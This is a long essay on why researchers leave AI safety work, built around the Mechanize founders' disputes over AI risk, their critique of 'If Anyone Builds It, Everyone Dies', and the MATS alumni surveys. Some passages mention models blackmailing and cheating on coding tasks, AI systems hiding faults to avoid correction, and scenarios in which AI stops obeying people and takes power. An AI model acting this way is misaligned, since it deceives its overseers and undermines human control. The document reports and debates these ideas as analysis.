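Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. In August, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of the staff and license the technology, without buying the company. The deal had gone through by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August, and more than ten engineers reportedly joined too. Erdil was a researcher there by November. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, without its founding team.

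So at least two of the three founders now do capabilities work inside one of the largest AI developers. Google DeepMind also employs safety researchers, but Google wanted the Mechanize staff to improve its models' coding.

### Sevilla changed his mind and stayed

Sevilla wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk "as I learned more and the situation unfolded". He was no longer very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but he worried about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. On balance he wanted AI to develop faster, so that people would benefit sooner. He stressed that these were his personal views and that Epoch's staff held a range of views.

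He also said that he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. When one commenter mistook him for a founder of Mechanize, he replied that he was neither leaving Epoch nor joining the company. He therefore changed his beliefs without leaving his job. He said he had changed his mind often and that announcing every change took too much time. This may be why some of Epoch's supporters learned of his views only when the dispute broke out.

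### Barnett's account and the comment from 2023

Barnett thinks a violent AI takeover is possible but unlikely. He thinks a peaceful takeover, in which AI systems gain legal rights and people hand them power through trade, employment and law, would probably be good or at least neutral. He wants faster progress because he expects AI to produce medical advances that could save billions of lives. He believes a pause would not meaningfully lower the chance of a violent takeover, and that the risk is small enough to accept even if it did.

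One of his reasons for optimism is the bootstrapping argument that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope also made, in which each aligned AI helps to align a slightly smarter one. He expects this to succeed because checking work is usually easier than doing it. A reader replied with results from OpenAI's work on "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which researchers had weaker models supervise stronger ones. Inserting intermediate models between the two helped on chess puzzles but not on learning to judge ChatGPT's answers, the task closest to ordinary alignment. The reader thought a chain might still work if each model in it were capable and well-meaning enough to reason carefully about what people would want, but producing such models is much of what the chain was supposed to achieve.

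Barnett also doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to take over by surprise.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thought that Barnett's position had moved further than Barnett admitted. He quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett described his "modal tale of AI doom", the version he found most likely. In it, AI systems gradually improve and take over nearly all labour. People retire and let the machines run things, keeping only titles of authority. The AI systems are content to serve at first, but their values drift and they eventually stop obeying people, who then lose power or die out. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", and said it could happen even with nearly perfect alignment and no deception.

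Kulveit contrasted this with an essay the founders published in 2025, which he paraphrased as "this is inevitable, good, and let's try to make it happen faster". In 2023 Barnett had also argued that the outcome was avoidable because people could ask AI systems to foresee it and suggest remedies. Kulveit did not find this argument in the later essay, and took the omission as a sign that clever people were justifying harmful work to themselves. Another participant thought the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, in which case the company could not have caused those views.

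Barnett replied that his views had changed on several questions of fact and value, but by less than Kulveit inferred. He still largely agreed with the old comment and still considered the scenario his best guess about how AI could go wrong. He said his mistake had been to write "disempowerment" without distinguishing violent seizure of power from voluntary transfer. His moral objection was, and remained, mainly to violent seizure.

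The 2023 comment supports each of them in part, because it is unclear about which stage of the story Barnett was judging. People cede power willingly in the middle of the story, and Barnett did not say in the comment that this was fine, which favours Kulveit. But the story ends with AI systems refusing to obey and with possible extinction, and a person can call that ending very bad without objecting to the earlier, willing transfer of power.

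### A change in probability or a change in values

Barnett has given several estimates that are easy to confuse. In 2023 he put his doom scenario below 50%. In a comment on MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, he wrote that its staff seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%. His lowest figure, about 1%, comes from a comment estimating the chance that all intelligent life from Earth will go extinct this century. He counted AI systems as intelligent life, so this figure excludes scenarios in which AI kills every human and survives. It is therefore not his p(doom), and comparing it with the earlier figures would suggest a fall that he never reported.

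A person's p(doom) can also fall without any change in their forecast. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI systems end up in charge at 60%, with 5% by force and 55% by consent. If they regard both as catastrophes, their p(doom) is 60%. If they later decide that a transfer by consent is acceptable, it falls to 5%. Kulveit's evidence suggests this kind of change, and Barnett himself says that his best guess about what could go wrong is largely the same.

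Barnett's decision to speed up AI depends on his values as well as his estimate of the risk. He gives substantial weight to people alive today, many of whom will die if medical advances come late. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, and counting only people now living, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses in expectation if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 20%, the delay has to remove about 1/27 of it. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to remove three-quarters of it, which hardly any single year of research could do.

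Someone who counts future generations equally gets a very different answer. One forum commenter estimated that a year's delay would lose one part in 10 billion of the resources that a civilisation from Earth could eventually use. If so, lowering the risk of losing everything by 0.01 percentage points would justify a million years of delay. Barnett rejects the premise that human extinction would mean losing everything. He calls it a devastating tragedy, but thinks future AI systems will probably matter morally and could build a valuable civilisation of their own. He is too uncertain to judge whether faster AI is good for all sentient beings in the long run, so he supports it for its clearer benefits to living people, provided that developers also take adequate safety measures.

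His support for faster AI therefore does not require a low estimate of the risk. He has said that supporting it makes sense to anyone who either thinks doom is unlikely or doubts that delay would make doom less likely.

Sevilla's reasoning is similar. He wrote that he would refuse to wait 100 years even if waiting cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. That delay would reduce the risk by an average of 0.14 percentage points per year, well under the break-even of 0.75, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today could refuse it and still think the risk is considerable. The choice was hypothetical, so the 15% is not necessarily his own estimate.

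### The founders' case against extinction

In November 2025, the founders replied to the best-known argument for doom, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI systems with alien goals, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book supports this argument with parables instead of evidence.

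The founders first object to the word "alien". The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by real models: Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The founders answer that these behaviours are rare and are all human vices. This is a good reply to the claim that models have alien drives, but it offers limited comfort. Dictators have human drives too, and an AI with ordinary human failings and extraordinary power could do enormous harm. The founders also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people more intelligent, should accept AI systems that are morally similar to people. That argument holds if the AI reliably resembles a decent person, including in untested situations.

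The complaint in the title is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. They say it proves little, because training rewards a chatbot for seeming friendly whatever its underlying goals are. The founders reply that by that logic, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, and nobody believes this without specific evidence. But people trust the colleague because they have long experience of other people, who rarely poison one another. The two sides disagree about how far similar trust should extend to a trained neural network.

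Barnett had made the same complaint about MIRI before, and a LessWrong commenter had replied that falsifiability is symmetric, so if two theories predict the same behaviour from today's models, that behaviour is not evidence for either theory over the other. Another commenter disagreed, because observation can refute a theory that predicts a green sky but not one that allows the sky to be green or not green. The founders are right that a theory should gain little credit for explaining events only after they happen. But they expect developers to find and fix problems, and that expectation is also compatible with both good behaviour and bad behaviour that is later fixed, so today's models test it only weakly.

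A reader of the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to demanding empirical evidence at all. The objection has some merit for an event that can happen only once, but someone who relies on theory alone still has to explain why that theory should be trusted over a rival one.

The founders' strongest argument is that developers can learn by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can observe failures and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

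A LessWrong reader answered that success with weak models does not remove the critical try. At some point people will rely for the first time on a system that could defeat them, having tested only systems that could not. How much this matters depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one, and on how long the middle stage lasts. The middle stage also helps less if an AI hides a fault because it expects people to correct it.

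The founders wrote their essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, so it barely addresses Barnett's own doom scenario, which requires neither alien goals nor deception. A forum commenter gave an economic reason to fear that scenario: once human labour is worthless but human land and capital are not, taking that property becomes more profitable than trading with its owners, which is roughly why people do not trade with most animals. When someone asked Barnett how people would then support themselves, he said automation would create such abundance that charity, welfare, family support, dividends, asset sales and a few jobs reserved for humans would be enough. The abundance is plausible, but most of those incomes depend on laws and property rights that AI systems would by then be administering, so he is assuming that they would keep respecting human claims.

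### Erdil's forecasts in November 2026

In November 2026, Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel is an investor in Mechanize. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that, even with a fixed stock of computers, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel's written summary (2026), gives Erdil's estimate as around 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

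Neither figure is a p(doom), since very fast improvement in AI could still end well. But the forecast matters for the founders' essay because their argument relies on the middle stage. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold acceleration, so developers who would otherwise have had two years to notice and fix a fault would have about five weeks. By Erdil's own estimate, there is a 10–20% chance that the middle stage becomes very short within three years.

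His timelines appear to have shortened. By the spring of 2025 he and Barnett had recorded a discussion for Epoch's podcast. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his forecast then at 30–35 years or more until AI transforms economic growth, compared with 10–15 for Barnett. In November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040, 14 years away. The two outcomes are not quite the same, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that he now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did when he left Epoch. Other things being equal, that would raise his estimate of the risk over the next few decades.

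He still thought it was too early to pause. But Patel, who had expected more of an argument, found that Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought the world needs a serious plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if safety may require a treaty.

### The charge of betrayal

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X. A forum commenter explained the charge by saying that Barnett had accepted money meant for AI safety and was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up. The commenter first wrote that the funders wanted to slow AI down, then accepted the correction that they had wanted to understand trends in AI without accidentally accelerating it.

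Barnett denied the accusation. He said that he had never redirected money given for slowing AI, that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that it did not plan to meaningfully use benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. A critic replied that the word "meaningfully" still allowed a lot of such use. Barnett asked for evidence of wrongdoing, and nobody in the exchange produced any. The commenter who had explained the charge then made a weaker claim, that Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had probably helped him see a business opportunity, and said that any fault might lie more with Epoch's founders. By that standard a great many people would be at fault, since nearly everyone who changes jobs takes knowledge along.

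One of Barnett's defenders said he had argued against slowing AI "in extreme depth on the public internet" for at least two and a half years, and so could not have betrayed a cause he had never joined. This argument clears him of the charge, but it also weakens the case for listing him among people who lost their belief in AI risk. Another defender, who disagreed with him about AI, described Epoch's funding as a fair trade between people whose values partly overlapped, in which the funders received the research they had paid for.

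Other critics were less interested in his sincerity. They thought a community could welcome an argument in a forum post and still object when someone acted on it by founding a startup that endangered other people. One commenter wondered whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised them, but granted that donors had arguably got the forecasts they wanted. Another thought the row was excessive, since ambitious AI startups usually fail and this one was unlikely to speed anything up more than negligibly. That prediction looks poor now that Google has paid so much for the company's people and technology.

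Sevilla also faced criticism for writing that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit from AI. He said it was frustrating to have to pretend he did not put them first. One commenter suspected that nobody would have objected to his love for his family if he had also been worried about AI, and many people who want to slow AI down do speak of protecting their children.

The dispute gives some idea of what can happen to people who leave publicly. Barnett still considered himself an effective altruist, and he complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value in the movement. At one point readers had voted his defence down to a score of −1, and a critic who found it unpersuasive asked them to stop because it deserved a hearing. Several people who opposed Mechanize also thought Elmore's words were unfair. The founders did not become outcasts either. A sponsor's notice in *Noam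 Brown* (Patel 2026) advertised an October panel on the intelligence explosion with Erdil, Sevilla, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. But a junior researcher who depends on a few grant-makers has more to lose by offending them than founders with wealthy investors do, and so has more reason to leave without explaining why.

Both sides feared that the field would become less open to disagreement. One forum member said that either effective altruism had less of an orthodoxy on AI risk than people supposed, or those who disagreed with it had stopped being effective altruists. A proposal to hire for closer agreement on values would also narrow the range of views. A forecasting group that employs only worried people will tend to publish pessimistic forecasts, and readers will learn less from them. The critic who questioned the word "meaningfully" called the founding of Mechanize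 a betrayal "of sorts", partly because funders who had been willing to support people with differing views would now hesitate. Shunning the founders would make the problem worse, because other doubters would keep quiet until they had left.

### How the four cases measure up

The table applies the three conditions for a belief-driven departure to each person.

| Person | Earlier safety work | Fall in own estimate | Link to a departure |
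|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Yes, if research meant to inform views of AI risk counts | Yes, by his own account, without figures | None; he stayed at Epoch |
| Matthew Barnett | Disputed | Not established; his figures describe different outcomes | Left; cites the benefits of faster AI |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Disputed, though he co-founded Epoch | No earlier estimate on record | Left; no personal account of a changed estimate |
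| Ege Erdil | Disputed | No earlier estimate on record; expects powerful AI sooner | Left; no personal account of a changed estimate |

Whether Epoch's research was safety work depends on why each person did it. Sevilla's stated purpose qualifies his work as safety work. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch but may have had a different purpose, and Barnett and Erdil could have done the same research out of curiosity about the economics of AI.

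Even if all three founders had been doing safety work, the available evidence does not show that their estimates of the risk fell. The evidence is strongest for Barnett, who admits that his views have changed, but the best-documented part of the change concerns which outcomes he would mind. Besiroglu and Erdil signed the essay against the extinction argument seven months after leaving Epoch, but it gives only their views at the time, not whether they had ever thought otherwise. A forum commenter who had listened to hours of their interviews was confident that the founders had never accepted the classic arguments for AI risk. If this outsider's reading is correct, their beliefs about AI risk changed little during their time at Epoch.

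## Separating a changed belief from other reasons for leaving

People arguing about Mechanize had to infer its founders' earlier beliefs from old forum comments, and most departures leave even less evidence. A fixed procedure for judging cases helps because observers bring their own expectations. Those who think AI risk is exaggerated will tend to attribute a resignation to a changed mind, and those who think it is grave will tend to attribute it to money or exhaustion.

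### How to judge a case

An investigator can start with the person's own dated statements from before and after the move, comparing only those about the same outcome over the same span of time. The next step is to check whether the person's estimate of the risk had already fallen when the new job or cause came into view, which is usually at the first serious conversation about it rather than the public announcement. The investigator can then list every other reason the person could have had for leaving, such as lack of money, burnout, family, a bad manager or doubts about their own usefulness, and consider whether any of them would have been enough without a change of belief.

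The last step is to grade the evidence.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | The person's own statement, dated close to the departure | It may omit motives that the person is ashamed of or unaware of |
| B | The person's own recollection, months or years later | The explanation may have changed since |
| C | Another person's inference | The observer may know little and want a particular answer |

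The claim that someone's estimate of AI risk fell needs a separate grade from the claim that this caused them to leave. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's case comes closest to an A on both, though he gave no figures. Vendrov's description of David Dalrymple's change of mind gets a C, and Dalrymple's own figures get an A.

### Departures with other causes

Jack Koch quit AI safety work because he believed that people can end their own suffering within years, as the Buddha is said to have done, and then teach others to do the same. He thought this might prevent more suffering than trying to make AI safe. His argument would be stronger if the safety problem were going to solve itself, but he did not think that was particularly likely. He wrote that AI safety was a serious concern, and he doubted how much his own efforts would change the outcome. His statement is therefore A-grade evidence that he left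 for a reason other than coming to see AI risk as lower.

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes enough practical obstacles to explain his departure without a change of belief. He had spent four years trying to become an independent researcher while living in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He called funding the main requirement, because it made everything else possible. Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his work, but then two grant-makers, including the Long-Term Future Fund, turned him down. He had only a bachelor's degree and gaps in his mathematics and machine learning, and for family reasons he would not move to a research hub. He also missed the satisfaction of software development, where he could tell whether his work was any good.

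People whose grant applications fail have a motive to decide that the problem was never very serious. Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment*, written about two months after his funding ended, shows no sign of this. In its full title he tells readers that they had better stay, and he said that he would still ideally work on reducing existential risk. By October 2020 he was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme. His LessWrong profile now points to projects that he helps to sponsor through Ashgro. A survey might have counted him as a leaver in the summer of 2020 but not a year later.

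A former employee of an effective altruist organisation quit the month FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors. The employee was burned out and disillusioned, and described leaving as hardly a deliberate decision. The organisation worked with governments on large projects, so the job may not have been AI safety work.

For years this person believed they had quit to be happy, and felt guilty about it. Then a friend suggested that anyone who takes AI risk seriously might do best to stop working on AI. The former employee had come to fear that money for AI safety had mainly sped AI up, and felt that the friend had said what they had been trying to say all along. They may be sincere, but they adopted this reason years after quitting and in a friend's words, which is why a recollection gets only a B. The reason also depends on believing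 that the risk is high.

Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In his resignation letter, reproduced in *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026), he warned of peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was, for himself and at the company, to let values govern actions. He planned to write, and perhaps to take a degree in poetry. The letter contains no risk estimate, and CNN thought it did not really explain why he was leaving. A count of people who left safety research would include him, but nothing in the letter suggests he had become less worried.

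Other resignations from the same year would mislead in the same way. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to run preparedness, which deals with severe risks from AI, at OpenAI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Geoffrey Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the UK's AI Security Institute for family reasons and would start a new organisation for alignment research. Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It calls him a researcher but doesn't say whether he worked on safety. Neither Sharma nor any of these four people reported that their estimate of the risk had fallen.

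People who estimate AI risk as high do not reliably leave either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and stayed at the company.

### Motivated reasoning in both directions

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion one wants while sincerely believing one has weighed the evidence fairly. People with well-paid jobs building AI have a motive to see the risk as low, since few people want to believe their work could kill everyone. People who work in AI safety have the opposite motive, because their salary and sense of mission depend on the danger being real.

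In experiments described by Carnegie Mellon University, participants acted as financial advisers and could earn a commission by recommending one investment over another. Those who learned about the commission before comparing the investments were more likely to recommend the one that paid them. They still tended to choose it when they later picked an investment for themselves, although it was the worse option, which suggests that they had convinced themselves it was better. The effect disappeared when the other investment was obviously better. The evidence about AI risk is far less clear, so people on both sides can easily persuade themselves of the view that benefits them.

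An older experiment gives weaker support. In 1995, Babcock and colleagues found that people who played opposing sides in a lawsuit settled less often if they knew their side before reading the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. They again found fewer settlements and judged the replication a success, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data mostly favoured no effect. If such biases are this small, a new job might shift someone's estimate of AI risk without turning a believer into a sceptic.

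Babcock and colleagues later removed the bias by asking participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. People who left and set out the best arguments against their new view therefore deserve somewhat more trust.

A company's staff may also give low estimates of AI risk because of whom the company hires. Practising lawyers overrate their own side's chances too, but they have some choice about which side they work for, so they may have been biased before they chose it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggests that an AI company could take reckless risks by selecting recruits who already hold convenient beliefs. Such recruits would give low estimates without having changed their minds.

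People in the field disagree about how much financial interests affect people's judgement. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, called the company's shares a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security. Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, thought friends and colleagues distorted their judgement far more than the shares did. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

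Some safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area share offices, homes and weekends with others in the field, so anyone who stops believing in the danger risks losing friends and housing as well as a salary. But many of their friends work for AI companies, which can make moving to one feel normal.

At least one donor has tried to weaken the incentive to stay worried about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he received a gift of cryptocurrency that, as he understood it, was meant partly to leave him free to change his mind.

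### What the order of events can prove

If someone lowered their estimate of AI risk before they had any thought of a new job, the prospect of that job did not cause the change. But the change may not be why they left, because they might have left for the money anyway. Something else could also have caused both. Exhaustion, for example, may make a researcher want to quit and also make them more receptive to reassuring arguments.

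If someone's estimate of AI risk fell only after they joined an AI company, the job may have biased them. It may also have given them better evidence, because staff can see unreleased models and unpublished safety work. The investigator should ask what they learned there and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

Published dates are often too late to show whether someone's beliefs changed before they began considering a new job. A post shows only that the writer's view had changed by the day it appeared, and a job announcement shows only that the job was settled by then. Suppose a researcher writes in March that her estimate of AI risk has fallen, and announces in June that she is joining an AI company. Although the post came first, her doubts may have begun in February, after a recruiter called her in January. They may also go back to the previous autumn, before the call.

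Matthew Barnett answered the charge that money had shaped his views by pointing to the order of events. He said he had no intention of starting an AI company until very shortly before Mechanize, and cited hundreds of comments and other messages since 2023 in which he doubted the case for AI risk. These messages are good evidence that the company did not cause his scepticism. He added that he could have kept quiet if he had been reasoning from self-interest. A forum reader replied that people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves. That is a fair reply to his argument about self-interest, but it does not weaken the evidence from the dates of his messages.

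In many cases there is no earlier statement to compare with what the person said on leaving. According to Alberto, a newsletter writer, Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned. Coxon's post is strong evidence of what he believed when he left, but it cannot show whether his alarm grew over three years or was there from the start.

### Whether a remaining 1% is a reason to stay

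Even a real fall in someone's estimate of AI risk may not be a good reason to leave. In *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, the forum note from June 2025, colleagues urged a researcher to keep working for the sake of the last 1%. They were comparing that 1% with nothing, but his choice was between safety work and the best other use of his time.

A hundredfold fall in the importance of safety work justifies leaving only if the work used to be less than 100 times as valuable as the researcher's best alternative. Suppose a single career has a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction when the risk is 1%. With 8 billion people alive, that career saves 800 lives in expectation. A researcher should then switch to malaria work if they could save 1,000 lives there, but not if they could save only 50. When disaster seemed nearly certain, the same safety career was worth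 almost 80,000 lives, so the researcher should have stayed in either case.

Counting future generations makes the 800 vastly larger, but it multiplies the value of preventing extinction by other means by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If a career in pandemic preparedness would remove the same share of pandemic risk as a career in AI safety would remove of AI risk, the researcher should switch only if he puts the chance of extinction from a pandemic above 1%.

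The case for leaving is stronger if the remaining danger is harder to reduce. In a comment under the note, its author called futures with short timelines, a sudden jump in AI's abilities and no alignment by default "pretty doomed". If most of the remaining 1% lies in such futures, one more researcher will achieve less. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host, copes with the uncertainty by acting as though she lives in a world where her efforts can make a difference. That may keep someone motivated, but it is a poor way to choose a job because it ignores how likely such a world is.

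The colleagues' requirement that people be more than 99% sure before leaving is also too strict. Hardly any careful person would claim that much confidence about a future technology, so nearly everyone in a community with this rule would have to stay.

### Why people keep their reasons to themselves

Someone who expects colleagues to argue that way may prefer to leave quietly. The note's author thought that many people in the community rely heavily on the idea that only safety matters, which would make a colleague's doubts unwelcome.

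Funding gives people another reason for caution. A former MIRI researcher who had criticised organisations in the field wrote that a grant-maker's representative had advised writing fewer "accusatory" posts to improve the chances of funding. The researcher wasn't sure whether to believe this, and also worried about losing friends and facing retaliation. This is one person's report about criticising organisations, but someone who doubts the danger from AI could have the same fears.

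Koch's post explaining why he quit had a score of −8 and no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers may have disliked his decision to leave less than his claim to know how to end suffering, but others thinking of posting their own reasons for leaving would see only the poor reception.

Burnout is common enough to consider when investigating why someone left. Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, surveyed about 80 people who worked on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. It promised anonymity and also invited people who had left such work. Of the respondents, 59% reported burnout, 56% reported guilt, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People under strain may have been more likely to respond, so the true rates could be lower. Guilt may also keep people who leave from explaining why, because they fear being judged.

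Employers can restrict what people say, or at least make them more careful. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI risk, as Lichtenberg recounts. Carlsmith showed his account of moving to Anthropic to communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. Koch, Möhn, Sharma and the former employee who quit after FTX do not mention confidentiality agreements in their accounts. This omission is only weak evidence that there were none, because such agreements can forbid people to mention them.

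Departures that come with a warning also reach far more people. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Sharma's letter reached about a million. Alberto observes that the news covers people who move between AI companies and neglects those who leave the industry for good. He assumes that many of them share Coxon's fears, but gives no evidence. People who left because they had stopped worrying would have had no warning to publish.

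## Counting departures with alumni and community surveys

Training programmes' alumni records can include people who stopped worrying about AI and left the field without publicly explaining why. A programme that traced all its alumni could measure attrition, the share of a starting group that has left by a later date. It would also have to ask about their beliefs to learn how many left because they had come to see less danger. The alumni surveys so far do neither, since many alumni don't answer and those who do mostly report where they work.

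### The 2024 MATS survey

MATS is a fellowship in which people do AI safety research with experienced mentors for a few months. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

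MATS first gave the capabilities figure as 7%, based on five people. It then found that two of them were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24. Two of the other three had answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics, which left one person, or 1.4%. Adding the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. That is reasonable, since counting late answers from only one group would bias the share. But excluding just four people lowered the share from 7% to 1.4%, so neither figure is good evidence of how common the move to capabilities work is.

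MATS published the three remaining people's own descriptions of their jobs. One was doing capabilities work on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at the same company. The third was at an incubator, working on startups meant to boost AI safety, which sounds more like safety work than capabilities work. MATS added that some alumni on safety teams at the big AI companies had ticked both the alignment box and the capabilities box. Ticking the capabilities box is therefore weak evidence that someone has left the field, and it doesn't indicate why they might have left.

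The respondents most likely to be leavers are the 15 or so who chose neither kind of work. Some of them may have been at university. One alumnus had a postdoctoral job on other topics and said they still thought about alignment in their spare time. That person counts as a leaver under the definition used here, because the work is now only a hobby, but nothing suggests that their estimate of the risk had fallen.

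### What the missing answers allow

The response rate was 46%, so the 72 alumni who answered came from a group of about 157, and about 85 did not answer. Of the 72, 56 were doing alignment work. The true share for the whole group was therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the other 85 were doing alignment work, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were.

| Share of the 85 non-respondents in alignment work | Alumni in alignment work | Share of all 157 |
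|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36% |
| 39%, half the respondents' rate | 89 | 57% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

By the same arithmetic, the share in capabilities work could be anywhere from 0.6% to 55%. Both ranges are 54 percentage points wide because 54% of alumni did not answer. A bigger programme with the same response rate would have equally wide ranges.

Narrowing the range of 36% to 90% requires an assumption or more information. If the people who didn't answer were like those who did, about 78% were in alignment work, give or take 7 points for chance. That assumption is hard to defend, because someone who has moved to a bank has little reason to fill in a form about a safety career. The bias could run the other way for some alumni, since people looking for work had a reason to stay in touch, and 39% of respondents said job recommendations would help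 them. A more cautious assumption is that non-respondents were no more likely than respondents to be doing alignment work. This lowers the ceiling to 78% but leaves the floor at 36%.

Raising the floor requires finding out what the missing people do. MATS said it was researching this separately, because alumni's jobs are usually public.

Even a complete list of jobs would not show how many people left because they came to see AI risk as lower. The questions MATS quotes in its report cover jobs, publications, contacts, career plans and the value of the programme, but not risk estimates or reasons for leaving. Respondents who had decided that AI was fairly safe could have said so in an open question about career plans, which asked for their "theory of change" (how they expected their work to do good) and advised them to spend less than five minutes on it.

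None of the answers that MATS selected for publication mentions coming to see AI risk as lower. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years, had begun to doubt that they would make much difference, and found short-term grants too stressful. Another, asked about the programme's negative effects, said it had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, and wondered whether this was for the better. Both sound like people who might leave, the first over work and money and the second because they felt they didn't belong.

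If every respondent outside alignment work had left because they came to see AI risk as lower, they would make up about a fifth of respondents, but the job descriptions make that very unlikely. Under the same extreme assumption, the share among all 157 alumni could be anywhere from zero to 64%.

Leaving after a short fellowship is also different from leaving a career. Fellows do paid safety research, so they meet the first condition for a departure, but many are only trying the field out. Someone who spends a summer on interpretability and then returns to a physics doctorate is closer to turning down a job than quitting one. Fellows may also be unusually committed, since 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Attrition among fellows may therefore be a poor guide to attrition among ordinary employees of safety organisations.

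The 2024 survey is also old. It reached people between about six months and two and a half years after they had finished, and it closed more than a year before Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit because he believed alignment was going well. If the behaviour of recent models has persuaded others to leave, the survey can't have counted them.

### Later figures from MATS

A smaller follow-up of MATS scholars who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 gives some idea of how much the job market matters. The percentages MATS reported are consistent with a group of 18. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. In December 2024, 17% had not found employment. Most had hoped to join one of the companies that build the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so succeeding. A scholar who gave up looking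 and took an ordinary software job would appear in a later survey as outside the field, and a reader might mistake this for a loss of interest.

In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni again, and 123 people from programmes 1.0 to 8.1 answered. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis intended to help improve how MATS selects fellows, describes the survey as opt-in and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". It recommends treating the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves. It gives no response rate, but MATS counted 446 fellows while recruiting for summer 2026. If that is roughly the right base, about 28% answered. Since the other 72% could all fall on either side of any question, the possible range for any result would be about 72 percentage points wide.

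The figures are also inconsistent. The text of the analysis gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but its table gives 83–100%. Across the 106 people in the table, about 95% are listed at a safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a leading AI company), so at least three-quarters must be in both columns. The question could have allowed several answers, or the analyst could have counted the companies as safety organisations, but in either case neither column shows the share of people doing safety work. The text also ranks skills below contacts among the benefits that alumni named, whereas the table ranks skills first, with 32 mentions. Until someone reconciles these numbers, the survey is useful mainly for its warning about who answered.

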